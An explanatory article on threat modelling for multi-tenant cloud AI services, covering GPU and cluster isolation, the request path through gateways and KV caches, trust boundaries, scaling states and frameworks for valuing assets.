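# Threat modelling for multi-tenant cloud AI services

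## How a cloud AI service works and what its threat model contains

A cloud AI service runs machine-learning models in data centres and sells access to them over the internet. Most are multi-tenant, meaning that many customers, or tenants, share the same machines, because one customer's requests rarely keep a graphics processor (GPU) busy and an idle GPU still costs money. A threat model of such a service describes what the system consists of, what can go wrong with it and what someone intends to do about it. Providers write threat models of their own services, and customers can write them before deciding what to entrust to a provider. Both need to know where a prompt goes after it leaves the customer's computer and how the model that answers it reached the machine it runs on.

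### Servers, clusters and shared GPUs

A provider can rent a tenant a whole physical server, called bare metal, but more often divides the server among several tenants. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, the core of an operating system, and the processor's virtualization features isolate it from the other virtual machines on the server. A container is a lighter alternative, a set of ordinary processes bundled with the files they need, and all containers on a server share one kernel. The Kubernetes documentation page *Multi-tenancy* rates containers as the weaker boundary for this reason. A flaw in the shared kernel can let a process escape its container and reach the host, where the other tenants' files are.

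Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers across a cluster of servers. Worker servers, or nodes, run the tenants' workloads in small groups of containers called pods, and a control plane holds the configuration and decides what runs where. Kubernetes has no built-in concept of a tenant, so operators usually give each tenant a namespace, a labelled compartment to which they attach permissions, quotas and network rules. By default, every pod can communicate with every other pod, and the traffic between them is unencrypted. Operators therefore have to build isolation, the property that one tenant can neither observe nor affect another. Reserving nodes for one tenant helps, but the same documentation warns that a skilled attacker could still use the permissions of a node's management agent to reach workloads elsewhere in the cluster. Separate clusters or separate hardware provide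 stronger isolation but cost more.

Operators can share a GPU among workloads by time-slicing or partitioning it. Under time-slicing, workloads take turns on one processor, and NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that they have no memory or fault isolation from each other. Multi-Instance GPU, a feature of NVIDIA's newer processors, partitions one into as many as seven instances, each with a separate path through the memory system. Operators can also time-slice a partition, so tenants may still share one even if a provider says it "partitions its GPUs". With large language models, tenants often share even a single running copy of the model, which handles their requests together.

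### One request, from key to answer

A customer sends a prompt to a language model over the internet with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The request passes through a load balancer to a gateway, which is a natural place to check the key and limit how much each customer may send. Google Cloud's *About GKE Inference Gateway powered by llm-d* describes these checks as available through an integration with Apigee, Google's product for managing APIs, so an analyst should confirm that the operator has switched them on.

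Red Hat (2026) traced what happens next in a cluster on Amazon's cloud that uses llm-d, an open-source system for serving language models. The gateway is a proxy, Envoy, which matches the request's web address to a route. Envoy then holds the request and queries a scheduler called the "endpoint picker". According to the llm-d project, the scheduler compares the available model servers by current load, the request's priority and what each server already has in its cache, then returns the address of the best one. Envoy forwards the request to that server. The proxy and the scheduler together make up the router.

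The pod runs an inference engine, in this case vLLM, which is also open source. The engine turns the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the GPU processes the whole prompt before producing the answer one token at a time. Processing the prompt yields intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which the engine stores in a KV cache. A later request that begins with the same text can reuse them. This is a cache hit, and it needs less computation. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls the technique "almost a free lunch", since it leaves the model's outputs unchanged, and names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose public endpoints use it. However, a cache hit makes the answer start sooner, so an attacker who times responses can learn something about other people's prompts. Operators can limit the sharing with a "salt", an extra value attached to a request.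 vLLM reuses cached results only among requests with the same salt.

The answer streams back through Envoy to the customer. In Red Hat's logs, the scheduler passes the response body back to the proxy, so the component that picks a server also handles the text of answers.

Some settings in this trace look routine but matter for security. All inference services in the cluster share one gateway. Red Hat's sample gateway listens for unencrypted HTTP and accepts routes from any namespace, which is fine in a demonstration but worth questioning in a live service. A client can set its own priority in a request header, so an operator who leaves that header unchecked lets any tenant move its requests ahead of other tenants'. If the scheduler goes down, the gateway in the sample's "fail-open" mode falls back on ordinary load balancing and requests keep flowing, whereas in "fail-close" mode it drops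 them. If the operator relies on the scheduler to enforce any rule about who may use which server, failing open leaves that rule unenforced during the outage.

The number of pods also changes, because autoscaling adds and removes machines or model copies with demand. llm-d's *Architecture* describes autoscaling based on signals such as the length of the request queue. One of llm-d's autoscalers also shifts traffic between variants of a model, such as versions with different numerical precision, to meet speed targets at the lowest cost. Serverless platforms start a customer's code only when a request comes in. According to *Serverless AI Security* (Pathade, Dhimam and colleagues, 2026), they scale from zero to thousands of simultaneous executions, with a delay (a "cold start") whenever the platform has to set up a fresh environment.

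### One model, from uploaded data to deployment

A model goes through several stages before it reaches the GPU. Suppose a customer wants a model that answers in the style of its support staff. The customer uploads example conversations to the provider's storage. A tuning job reads them along with a base model, which the provider or a third party trained earlier. The job either adjusts the base model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or trains an adapter, a small add-on that modifies the base model at run time. The result goes into a registry, which stores model versions for the serving system to fetch. Pathade and colleagues list the stages of deployment as writing the model to a file, configuring its environment, building an interface, packing everything into a container and monitoring it in use.

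The last part of the service is the public model name that customers send requests to. Kubernetes' *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025) described a configuration object that maps such a name, for example "gpt-4-chat", to whichever model the operator runs, with a policy for splitting traffic. The operator can then change the model without customers changing their code.

For the customer this is an opaque pipeline, a chain of training or serving steps that they rely on but cannot inspect. The base model, the software libraries and the container image all came from elsewhere, and any of them could carry a fault or a planted change. The customer's data also remain in the service after the upload. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) surveys what large cloud providers promise and finds that their guarantees for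 models borrow from older definitions of data privacy, namely encryption in storage, on the network and during processing. Encryption protects only part of what the customer handed over, because a model trained on private records can leak them through its answers even if the records themselves stay encrypted throughout.

The request path and the model path meet inside the inference engine. When several tenants' adapters run on one base model, the same prompt produces different intermediate results under each adapter, so vLLM includes the adapter's identity when it labels cached blocks to keep those results separate.

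### Who secures what

How much a customer must defend depends on whether it buys infrastructure, platform or software as a service (IaaS, PaaS or SaaS). Microsoft divides an AI system into a platform (the model and the infrastructure that runs it), an application built on the platform, and people's use of that application. It assigns responsibility for securing each part according to the type of service.

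| What the customer buys | The provider secures | The customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines (IaaS) | Buildings, hardware, the division of servers between tenants | Its models, data, serving software and applications |
| A managed platform for tuning and serving (PaaS) | The machinery that trains, stores and runs models | Uploaded data, access settings, its own application |
| Tokens from a ready-made model, paid for by volume | The model and nearly the whole request path | The API key, its application, what it puts in prompts and does with answers |

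The standard cloud service labels don't fit the sale of tokens well. Microsoft classes its Azure OpenAI Service, which lets customers call ready-made models, as a platform, and finished products such as Copilot as SaaS. But a customer that only sends prompts controls far less than one that tunes and deploys its own model, so a threat model should describe the actual arrangement rather than rely on the label. Even with a finished product, Microsoft leaves the customer responsible for how its people use the service and for the data they enter or receive.

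A company that sells tokens may itself rent its machines from a GPU cloud, a provider that mainly rents out graphics processors for AI work. The company is then both a provider and a tenant, and its customers depend on the GPU cloud's isolation even though they have no contract with the GPU cloud.

### Four questions

Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, the work of fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The representation may be a diagram, a table or a sketch on a whiteboard. The questions to put to it are these:

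1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) dates the development of the framework's wording to 2006–2014. He prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" pushes a team to analyse the entire system, including the finished parts. He also asks modellers to state their perspective. This is nearly essential for a cloud AI service, because the provider and the tenant see different parts of the system, and a threat to one may be an ordinary business decision for the other.

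Shostack's preference for small scopes is harder to follow in a multi-tenant service. He argues that each team should model the part it works on, and that ever larger views of a system yield a smaller share of findings anyone can act on. This is probably true of most software. But when the cache team wants reuse and the accounts team wants separation, neither team's diagram shows the conflict. Somebody has to own a model of the parts that tenants share. *Threat Modeling for Cloud Infrastructures* (Alhebaishi, Wang and Singhal, 2018) found few attempts to model cloud infrastructure at all, and attributed this to its size and complexity compared with a traditional company network.

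The third question can have non-technical answers. An organisation can reduce a risk, remove the feature that causes it, accept it or transfer it, for example by contract. For the fourth question, Shostack prefers the wording "Did we do a good job?" because "good enough" draws attention away from the long run, where the evidence is whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer problems than before. Any single review also goes out of date when a service resizes itself by the hour. *Cloud Threat Modeling 2025* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) therefore calls for threat models that are continuously updated as the system changes.

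STRIDE and MITRE ATLAS help with the second question. STRIDE comes from Microsoft's *The Threats To Our Products*, a 1999 memo by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, and stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's own action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one should not have). Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* explains that the analyst checks each element of the diagram for each kind of threat. The memo leaves implementation flaws and their repair to later steps, and the six categories don't indicate how likely a threat is or how much harm it would do. MITRE ATLAS starts from attacks instead. It is a public knowledge base of techniques against AI systems, with case studies and countermeasures, and complements the broader ATT&CK catalogue of conventional attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows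 through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, monthly updates and a filter that separates mature threats from emerging ones. The analyst still has to work out which entries apply to the service, whether their preconditions hold there, and what an attacker would gain by succeeding.

### Risk amplifiers

Neither aid covers the design features that make familiar attacks worse, and these features set cloud AI services apart more than new attacks do. A risk amplifier is a design feature that lets more attackers reach an asset, raises the loss from one compromise, or delays discovery of the compromise. An asset is anything whose disclosure, alteration or loss would harm someone.

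Sharing a GPU makes it easier for attackers to reach. An outsider must break into a company to reach a GPU in the company's own server room, but anyone who opens a public cloud account may get the next slot on a time-sliced GPU. An attacker who gets that slot is a co-tenant with no memory isolation to overcome.

Autoscaling raises the loss from a stolen API key. With a fixed set of machines, the thief can waste at most the capacity of those machines, but an autoscaler starts more machines to handle the extra traffic, and under pay-per-use pricing the victim gets the bill. Pathade and colleagues list this as "denial of wallet".

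Opacity harms customers by delaying their detection of tampering. If someone replaces the model behind a public name with a tampered one, the customer's requests still succeed, and the only sign the customer can see is a change in the answers.

The pairings are loose, and an analyst should check each feature for all three effects. Time-slicing also delays discovery, because NVIDIA's standard tool for exporting GPU measurements cannot attribute them to individual containers while time-slicing is on. Scaling can delay discovery too. Pathade and colleagues note that the volume and variety of activity on serverless platforms help an intruder hide.

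Even so, most customers would not run such a system better themselves. A large provider can fix a flaw in its inference engine for every tenant at once, perhaps well before a small company's staff would have got to it, and capacity built for thousands of customers can absorb a flood of traffic that would overwhelm one firm's servers. Google Cloud points out that tenants of one cluster share a control plane, which centralises operations, security and auditing. Microsoft advises organisations to begin with SaaS because it requires the least expertise, though Microsoft sells SaaS and its advice concerns workload, not measured rates of compromise. Pathade and colleagues cite a 220% rise in vulnerabilities discovered in open-source AI projects between November 2023 and April 2024, in tools that include the Triton inference server and Ray, a system for distributed computing. A customer that leaves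 the shared service to host its own model has to patch software like this itself, so anyone who recommends leaving should extend the threat model to the replacement.

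## Mapping the service and its trust boundaries

The first of the four questions, "What are we working on?", calls for a map of the service. Drawing one takes five steps:

1. Choose whose threat model it is: the provider's, a reseller's or an end customer's.
2. List the components.
3. Draw the flows of data and of control between them.
4. Mark every place where two tenants share something.
5. Mark what the modeller cannot see.

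The aim is to find the trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parties that do not fully trust each other.

### The example service

Providers rarely publish enough about their infrastructure for an outsider to map it. Alhebaishi and colleagues worked around this by designing two fictional data centres from real Cisco, VMware and OpenStack components. The example service is also fictional.

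The provider rents GPUs from a GPU cloud at $3 per GPU-hour and sells tokens. It runs everything on one Kubernetes cluster, normally with 10 GPUs and with up to 100 under load, so the GPU bill ranges from $30 to $300 an hour. It has three tenants. A hospital transcription firm sends in rough transcripts of consultations and gets back corrected ones. A reseller buys tokens and sells them under its own name to customers the provider never deals with. These two tenants share running copies of a base model. The third tenant, a small model developer, has uploaded the weights of its own model, which the provider runs on GPUs from the same pool. The provider's staff monitor the cluster with a single key that gives read access to every tenant's logs.

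### Three viewpoints

Who counts as an outsider depends on whose viewpoint the map is drawn from. *Tyche* (2025), which proposes a way of isolating software in the cloud, works through a case of complete mutual distrust. The user won't trust the cloud provider or the model's owner with prompts, the owner won't trust the other two with the weights, and the cloud provider trusts neither of them. A single map can't serve all three, because they have different things to protect and different parties to protect them from.

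One serving system can need two threat models. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) uses two, and treats the serving software as untrusted in both. The first trusts the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and would suit a provider worried about outsiders and buggy code. The second would suit a hospital firm worried about the provider. It doesn't trust the operating system or the hypervisor, because a privileged administrator might be collecting users' data for training.

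Alhebaishi and colleagues drew separate attack surfaces for end users, tenants and the cloud's own operators. Their tenants rent virtual machines, so they start inside the data centre, and the hypervisor is the first barrier they face. Operators can bypass the hypervisor and attack switches or storage directly. A customer that buys tokens doesn't fit this scheme neatly. The hospital firm is a tenant commercially, but it can only send requests over the internet, so it starts from roughly the same position as their end user.

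The reseller's map needs to show its boundaries with both the provider and its own customers. To the provider, the reseller is one tenant with one API key. If the provider separates cached prompts by tenant, all the reseller's customers still share one partition, and only the reseller knows enough to separate them. Those customers are also worse off than the hospital firm because, as *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out, a reseller's customer cannot verify which model is answering unless someone adds a way to check.

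### Components and flows

Zhou and colleagues' five layers make a reasonable checklist of components: the supply of models, the inference engine, the interface that checks keys and bills for tokens, the application that assembles each prompt, and whatever happens to the output. To set the scope, an analyst can borrow a rule from FedRAMP, the US government's security certification programme for cloud services. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) includes anything likely to handle federal customers' data or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The same test applies to metadata and outside suppliers. In the example, this brings in the billing records, the monitoring system and the GPU cloud, which a diagram of "the AI system" could easily omit.

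Most people draw the data flows first, because a prompt's path is obvious. Control flows are harder to find. They include the autoscaler's requests for new machines, the registry's delivery of a new model and the administrators' connections. Securosis' *The Universal Cloud Threat Model* notes that in a public cloud the administrative management plane faces the internet, so the map should show it as an entry point. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* states that tenants who can reach a cluster's Kubernetes interface must not share that cluster. The example service follows this rule, since its tenants can only send requests to models. Giving the model developer direct access to the cluster would break the rule.

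Zhou and colleagues place trust boundaries between the client and the interface, between tenants, between customer and provider, and between the provider and its suppliers of data, models and software. They put a fifth inside the prompt, where the developer's instructions, the user's input and text from outside sources meet. Current models have no mechanism to enforce this boundary, because they receive all three kinds of text as tokens in one sequence.

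The example needs one more trust boundary, between the model provider and the GPU cloud. *CloakLM* (2026) describes a model provider that controls the software but gives up physical control of the hardware and cannot audit the infrastructure's operators or other customers. The weights also stay unchanged in GPU memory for long periods, so someone with access to the hardware could collect them a piece at a time.

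### What tenants share, and what the modeller cannot see

Separate accounts and quotas can hide state that tenants share. In *Cooldown Landmines*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied LiteLLM, a gateway that gives each tenant its own quota but keeps one set of failure records for all tenants. When a model server appears to fail, the gateway temporarily stops using it. The researchers found that two requests from one tenant, both rejected for exceeding that tenant's own quota before they reached a model, could make the gateway stop using two working servers and send another tenant's traffic to a fallback. The attacker had to know the servers' internal identifiers, which the experimenters supplied, so the test doesn't show how hard they would be to discover. If the fallback is in another region, rerouting traffic there could put a hospital firm in breach of its own rules on where data may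 go.

For each component, the analyst should ask what one tenant's requests write there that the service later reads when handling another tenant's requests. The question is just as useful inside a single company. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a private cluster on which departments share host logs, GPU memory and possibly a cache of prompt prefixes. Its operators rely on GPU partitions, network rules and access tokens to keep departments apart. The part of the cluster that serves the large models is not partitioned, and none of these measures appears to work inside the inference engine, where prefix reuse happens.

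A map of the service needs to mark blind spots, or readers will assume the blank areas are safe. Blind spots remain even when a customer rents a whole server. Lambda, a GPU cloud, advertises "full hardware control" on its bare-metal machines, but it operates the controller that monitors the hardware and manages start-up. The customer's operating system also cannot reach the network processor. This isolation protects the network processor from a tenant who has taken over the host, but it leaves the renter with components it can't inspect.

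Writing the assumption next to each blind spot helps because reasonable people make opposite assumptions. *Here is a GIFT* leaves tampering with answers out of scope because it assumes users can detect significantly degraded or incorrect answers. Zhou and colleagues hold that a customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect that a provider has substituted another model or miscounted tokens. Both could be right about different degrees of change, but a hospital firm should probably plan for subtle changes.

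This is the example service from the three viewpoints:

| Part of the service | Provider's map | Reseller's map | Hospital firm's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital firm's application and recordings | Only the prompts that arrive | Absent | Complete |
| Reseller's gateway and customers | One tenant with one API key | Complete | Absent |
| Provider's gateway and scheduler; all tenants share them | Complete | A web address and published limits | A web address and published limits |
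| Base model and KV cache; the hospital firm and the reseller share them | Complete, except for the model's training history | A model name, response times and token counts | A model name, response times and token counts |
| Developer's model; it draws on the common GPU pool | Weights and requests, but no training data | Absent | Absent |
| Logs and the monitoring key; they cover all tenants | Complete | Whatever the contract discloses | Whatever the contract discloses |
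| GPU cloud's hardware and management network; its other customers share them | The rented machines, from the operating system up | At most a supplier's name | At most a supplier's name |

The monitoring key is the most worrying entry because it crosses the boundaries between all three tenants, which the gateway otherwise separates by API key. Even an accurate diagram of the hospital firm's own system might not show this key, so the firm has to ask who can read the logs and whether they contain the text of prompts.

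### Drawing states

A design-time diagram of the example service shows 10 GPUs, but on a busy afternoon there may be 90 more, each with its own copy of a model and its own credentials. *ThreatPro* (2022) identified the broader problem that graphical security models assume the connections between assets stay fixed. *A Continuous Risk Assessment Methodology for Cloud Infrastructures* (2022) noted that two common tools, OWASP Threat Dragon and Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, cannot follow changes continuously because they depend on hand-built data-flow diagrams.

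A map of which workload is running on which GPU can change too quickly to redraw by hand. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts an idle model to sleep, keeps its weights in the server's main memory and lets other work use its GPUs. The researchers replayed a week of request records from 1,100 GPUs that served mostly little-used models. If models slept after 60 seconds without a request, their waking would interrupt the other work about 99 times a day on each GPU, or roughly every 15 minutes. The other work had a GPU for a median of 62 seconds at a time. Raising the threshold to five minutes cut the interruptions to 16 a day. These figures come from a simulation of one company's traffic, and GPUs would switch between workloads less often in a service with steadier demand.

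The number of GPUs can also stay the same while the models using them change. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) describes a system that shares a fixed pool of GPUs among several models and switches capacity between them within seconds. An operator who monitors only the size of the pool would miss these changes.

A practical map shows the few states that recur and omits the number of machines. Each state belongs to a particular model or machine, so one model can be idle while another is at its limit.

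| State | In the example service | What to mark |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The developer's model has no requests; its weights wait in main memory while another model uses the GPUs | One tenant's weights on a machine that is working for others |
| Scaling up | The GPU cloud supplies more machines, which load software and weights | Where each new machine gets its software, weights and credentials |
| At the limit | All 100 GPUs are busy, at $300 an hour | Whose requests go first, and where the overflow goes |
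| Scaling down | Machines finish their requests and leave the pool | Where logs and caches go, and which credentials outlive the machine |
| Handover | The machine goes to the GPU cloud's next customer | Who erases what, and who checks |

The idle row assumes that the example service uses sleeping models of the kind Shi and colleagues describe. *PhOSv1* (2026) explains that in an ordinary scale-up, the scheduler picks idle GPUs, starts inference engines and loads the weights, and requests queue until the engines are ready. The largest model Shi and colleagues measured took over four minutes to start cold and about four seconds to wake from sleep. Sleeping models are therefore attractive to operators, even though they leave one tenant's weights on a machine that other tenants are using.

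Configuration files show how long some states last. The production service in *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) runs between one and eight instances, with enforced pauses of 10 minutes for adding capacity and 20 minutes for removing it, so extra instances keep running well after the traffic that required them has gone.

Handover comes in two forms. When a whole machine goes back to the pool, NVIDIA's clean-up procedure erases disks, overwrites memory, cleans up the high-speed network, resets the platform and ends with a checklist. A loan between two models takes seconds and leaves the server running, so the analyst has to find out separately what clears the GPU's memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) used a method that would suit this check, planting a new random identifier for each tenant in every trial, then inspecting memory after the request finished and again after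 the software released the session.

### Inferring the map from the running system

Software can draw part of the map. Pecka, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automated Threat Modeling of Cloud-Based Systems Through Extracting Software Architecture*, take five steps and repeat them as the system changes:

1. Collect the configuration (components, network zones, interfaces and access rules) and record which components actually communicate.
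2. Build a graph with components as points and observed traffic as lines, and flag any line that no access rule permits.
3. Convert the graph into a threat model in which zones become trust boundaries.
4. Apply STRIDE and similar catalogues to every element, with extra scrutiny for traffic that crosses a boundary, and look up known vulnerabilities.
5. Rank the threats and propose fixes.

They tested the method on a system for building and releasing software. Its eight components, including a model registry, an inference service and a store of training data, were divided into three zones. They deployed the system on their own virtual machines, on Kubernetes and on Amazon's cloud, and planted 17 types of weakness in each deployment. Seven involved machine learning, such as a build server that could overwrite the training data. The method found all 17 on all three platforms. Six existing scanners,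 run with default settings, each found between one and eight of the 17 (6–47%), and none found any of the seven machine-learning weaknesses.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same team chose the weaknesses, planted them and designed the detection, and it reports no false-alarm rate. The team also acknowledges that the scanners could detect four of the machine-learning weaknesses with custom rules. On Kubernetes, the method runs two of the scanners it is compared with, and they take up 31 of its 33 seconds. The better argument for the method is that it compares rules with traffic. According to Pecka and colleagues, the remaining three machine-learning weaknesses can be confirmed only by watching components communicate, which a scanner that reads configuration files never does.

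The method's slowness limits its use under autoscaling. A full run took 192 seconds on the virtual machines, nearly all of it spent capturing traffic, and about 60 seconds on Amazon's cloud, where the flow records arrived 58 seconds late on average. The median GPU loan in Shi and colleagues' replay lasted about as long as the Amazon run, so some arrangements would be over before the map was ready. The method also misses any connection that isn't used during the observation, so Pecka and colleagues ran complete workflows first. The operator of the example service would have to push it to 100 GPUs on purpose for the "at the limit" state to appear. Pecka and colleagues tested three to five machines per platform and left production scale to future work.

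A more serious gap for multi-tenant AI is that the method doesn't show what tenants share inside a component. It identifies traffic by address and port, so two tenants who share a KV cache produce the same line on the graph, from the gateway to the engine. LiteLLM's shared failure records would be just as hard to see. A person still has to mark this sharing. The method also needs access to the configuration, so the provider can run it on the cluster but the hospital firm can't.

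### When to redraw

Cloud Security Alliance's *It’s Time to Make Cloud Threat Modeling Continuous* (2025) lists eleven events that should prompt an update, each with an owner and the information to collect. With illustrations from the example service added, they are:

- a new or reworked design
- a change to the infrastructure's settings, such as a higher limit than 100 GPUs
- a new entrance from the internet
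- a change in identities or permissions, such as another team receiving the monitoring key
- a new outside supplier, or a larger role for an existing one
- a new model or tool
- a new kind or location of data, such as audio from the hospital firm
- a change in the cloud provider's services or default settings
- an incident or the findings of a simulated attack
- an audit
- a fixed date, for example every quarter for the most critical systems

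Routine scaling isn't on the list, and it doesn't need to be if the map already includes the states the service scales between. Growing from 10 GPUs to 60 then leaves the map unchanged, but lending idle GPUs to outside customers for the first time changes it, even if the total number of GPUs stays the same.

Customers have a harder time, because they may not hear about a change until after it is made. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) tells providers not to send formal notices when they add or remove capacity to follow demand. A provider that adds a model to an AI service the government has already approved, without exposing federal data to new services, must give notice within 10 business days after finishing. It must give at least 30 business days' notice before replacing a critical infrastructure supplier or starting to train on federal customers' data. These deadlines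 protect federal agencies, but the hospital firm gets whatever notice its contract requires, so it should ask for advance warning of a new GPU cloud, a new use of its data and any change in who can read the logs.

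## Listing the assets and assigning them value

The next step is to list the assets and assign each a value, because a map shows where the parts of a service are and who can reach them, but not which would be worst to lose. The model and the customers' data are obvious assets. The monitoring key in the example service is easier to overlook because nobody would want it for its own sake, but it gives access to the logs of all three tenants.

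*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of the chipmaker Intel (2025), separates assets that are valuable in themselves from stepping stones, which are valuable because they protect other assets or lead to them. In its example, encrypted personal data is valuable in itself and the decryption key is a stepping stone. The key matters only because of the data, but a thief needs both to read the data.

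The Intel researchers start from assets because attacks keep changing. An analyst who works from a catalogue of attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS, has to review the system again for each new one and needs to see every part of it. A list of assets and what an attacker could do to each covers many attacks. The researchers recommend using both approaches where possible.

### Eight types of AI asset

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues sort AI assets into eight types:

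| Type | What it includes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The user's prompt, conversation history, system prompt, retrieved documents, tool descriptions and results | Nothing inherently, though one model's output is often another's input |
| Outputs | Generated text, error messages, requests to tools | Inputs, model parameters |
| Output details | Confidence scores, sources, explanations | Inputs, outputs, model parameters |
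| Datasets | Raw and encoded data, labels, records of origin | Source data; the trained model also reveals part of its training data |
| Model parameters | Weights, activations (intermediate results), updates | Training data, validation results; inputs affect activations |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Company rules and regulations that the model must meet | Validation data |
| Validation or monitoring results | Accuracy figures, error analyses, signs that behaviour is changing | The criteria, inputs, outputs, output details |
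| Hyperparameters | Model architecture, settings for data processing and training | Validation and monitoring results |

An attacker who controls one asset usually has weaker control over whatever depends on it. Someone who can rewrite the training data can influence the model but can't choose its weights. Controlling one component also gives an attacker weaker control over the whole. An attacker who writes a tool's description can add text to a prompt without being able to read the rest of it.

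Some of the dependencies form a loop. Inputs and outputs affect monitoring results, monitoring results inform the next round of training, and training changes the model and its outputs. If a provider retrains a shared model on monitoring results, one tenant's prompts can affect the answers other tenants get.

The KV cache would count as activations, under model parameters, although its contents come from tenants' prompts. If a provider left this entry to its model team, the team could miss what tenants stand to lose. The inventory should therefore list everyone with a stake in an asset, as well as the team that runs it.

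The model developer's training data also belong on the provider's list, because the model the provider runs can leak some of them through its answers, even though the provider never received them. Validation results belong there as well, because they record the model's biases and failures, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call "invaluable guides for subsequent attacks".

### What a cloud service adds

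The eight types cover a model and its data but leave out much of the service around them. When the Intel researchers applied their method to a coding assistant, they listed its credentials for a software registry and its access to a command shell, neither of which fits any of the eight types. A cloud service needs at least five more types: credentials, quota, compute capacity, logs and routing control.

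Credentials include the tenants' API keys, the provider's login to the GPU cloud and any secrets a new machine receives when it starts. Attackers use them to reach other assets, and the credentials themselves take almost no effort to replace.

Quota is a tenant's right to use a certain amount of the service. If someone else uses up a tenant's quota, the tenant can't work, even though every machine is running. Compute capacity is the easiest asset to price, because the GPU cloud provider bills for it. The example service pays $7,200 a day at its limit.

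Logs may hold copies of prompts and answers, in which case they are as sensitive as the originals, and a thief who reads them harms the tenants. Logs are also evidence, so deleting them harms any investigation. *Magerit 3.0*, the Spanish government's method for analysing risk (Ministerio de Hacienda y Administraciones Públicas), treats accountability, the ability to establish who did what and when, as a matter of keeping activity logs intact.

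Routing control is the ability to decide which model a public name refers to and which server receives a request. Anyone who controls routing for the example service's shared base model could read or replace the answers sent to the hospital firm, the reseller and the reseller's customers.

### What a loss would cost

Magerit defines an asset's value as the damage its loss would cause, which may have little to do with its price. This damage includes the cost of replacement and staff time, lost income, lost confidence, penalties, damage to other assets inside or outside the organisation, injury to people and environmental damage. If someone copied the hospital firm's transcripts, the firm would still have the originals and would pay nothing to replace them. Nearly all the damage would come from penalties, lost contracts and harm to patients.

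Each asset needs separate values for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, a leaked transcript may embarrass a patient, while one altered to show the wrong dose could injure them.

Availability is harder to value because the damage isn't proportional to the length of an outage. In one of Magerit's examples, a stoppage of up to six hours has no consequences for an organisation. The damage rises after that and again after two days, and a stoppage of more than a month puts the organisation out of operation. The organisation should therefore spend nothing on preventing stoppages shorter than six hours. In a shared service, every tenant has its own thresholds. A four-hour outage might do the hospital firm very little harm if doctors can wait until evening for their notes, but the reseller could lose customers.

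### What the valuation frameworks produce

The main frameworks either value assets for one organisation at a time or don't assign values at all, so none of them assigns value across several services with different owners.

US federal agencies use *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), which the US standards agency NIST published in 2004. It defines three levels of impact (low, moderate and high) for a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. High means severe or catastrophic harm, such as loss of life or an organisation's inability to perform a primary function. For each of the three properties, a system's level is the highest level of any information on it.

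In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor data and office records. The sensor data don't need to be confidential, but their integrity and availability rate high. The office records rate low on all three. The system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because disclosing how the system itself works could also do harm.

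Password files and cryptographic keys need as much protection as the most sensitive user data on the system. If the hospital transcripts rate high, so does the monitoring key. Even with 100 hospital firms, the key would still rate high, because that is the top of the scale. FIPS 199 does count harm to individuals, such as the patients. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft, proposed taking better account of privacy when agencies choose a level.

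An earlier edition of the Spanish method, Ministerio de Administraciones Públicas' *MAGERIT* (2006), shares this limitation in its qualitative version, which gives a supporting asset the highest value among the assets that depend on it. If readers treat the levels as powers of ten, as the manual suggests they may, 100 tenants at level 5 could together lose as much as one tenant at level 7, but the asset they share would still get level 5.

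*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC 27005, 2022) separates primary assets, which are the information and processes an organisation values, from supporting assets such as hardware and software. It mentions contracts and networks of dependencies as part of an organisation's surroundings, but it describes harm only as harm to "an organization", so a tenant's loss counts in the provider's analysis only if it also hurts the provider.

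*Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) describes a method from MITRE, the research organisation behind ATLAS. Analysts link an organisation's objectives to tasks, tasks to system functions, and functions to assets. They weight each link by how badly losing the lower item would affect the one above it, from a negligible effect to total failure, and can then simulate the failure of one or more assets. The method ranks assets by their importance to the organisation's objectives.

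Valuing assets by what depends on them suits outages better than theft. If the gateway between a power company's office and control networks fails, operators can't monitor the supply of electricity. If someone steals a cloud AI service's monitoring key, the service keeps running while the thief reads the logs. The key would probably rank low unless the analysts had listed the secrecy of tenants' prompts as an objective. Each tenant also has its own mission, and Kertzner and colleagues acknowledge that often no single person or organisation fully understands what depends on an asset.

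FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) expresses risk as a sum of money. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) summarises it as a model of how often a loss event happens and how large the loss would probably be. Unlike levels, sums of money can be added across tenants, but someone has to decide whose losses to include.

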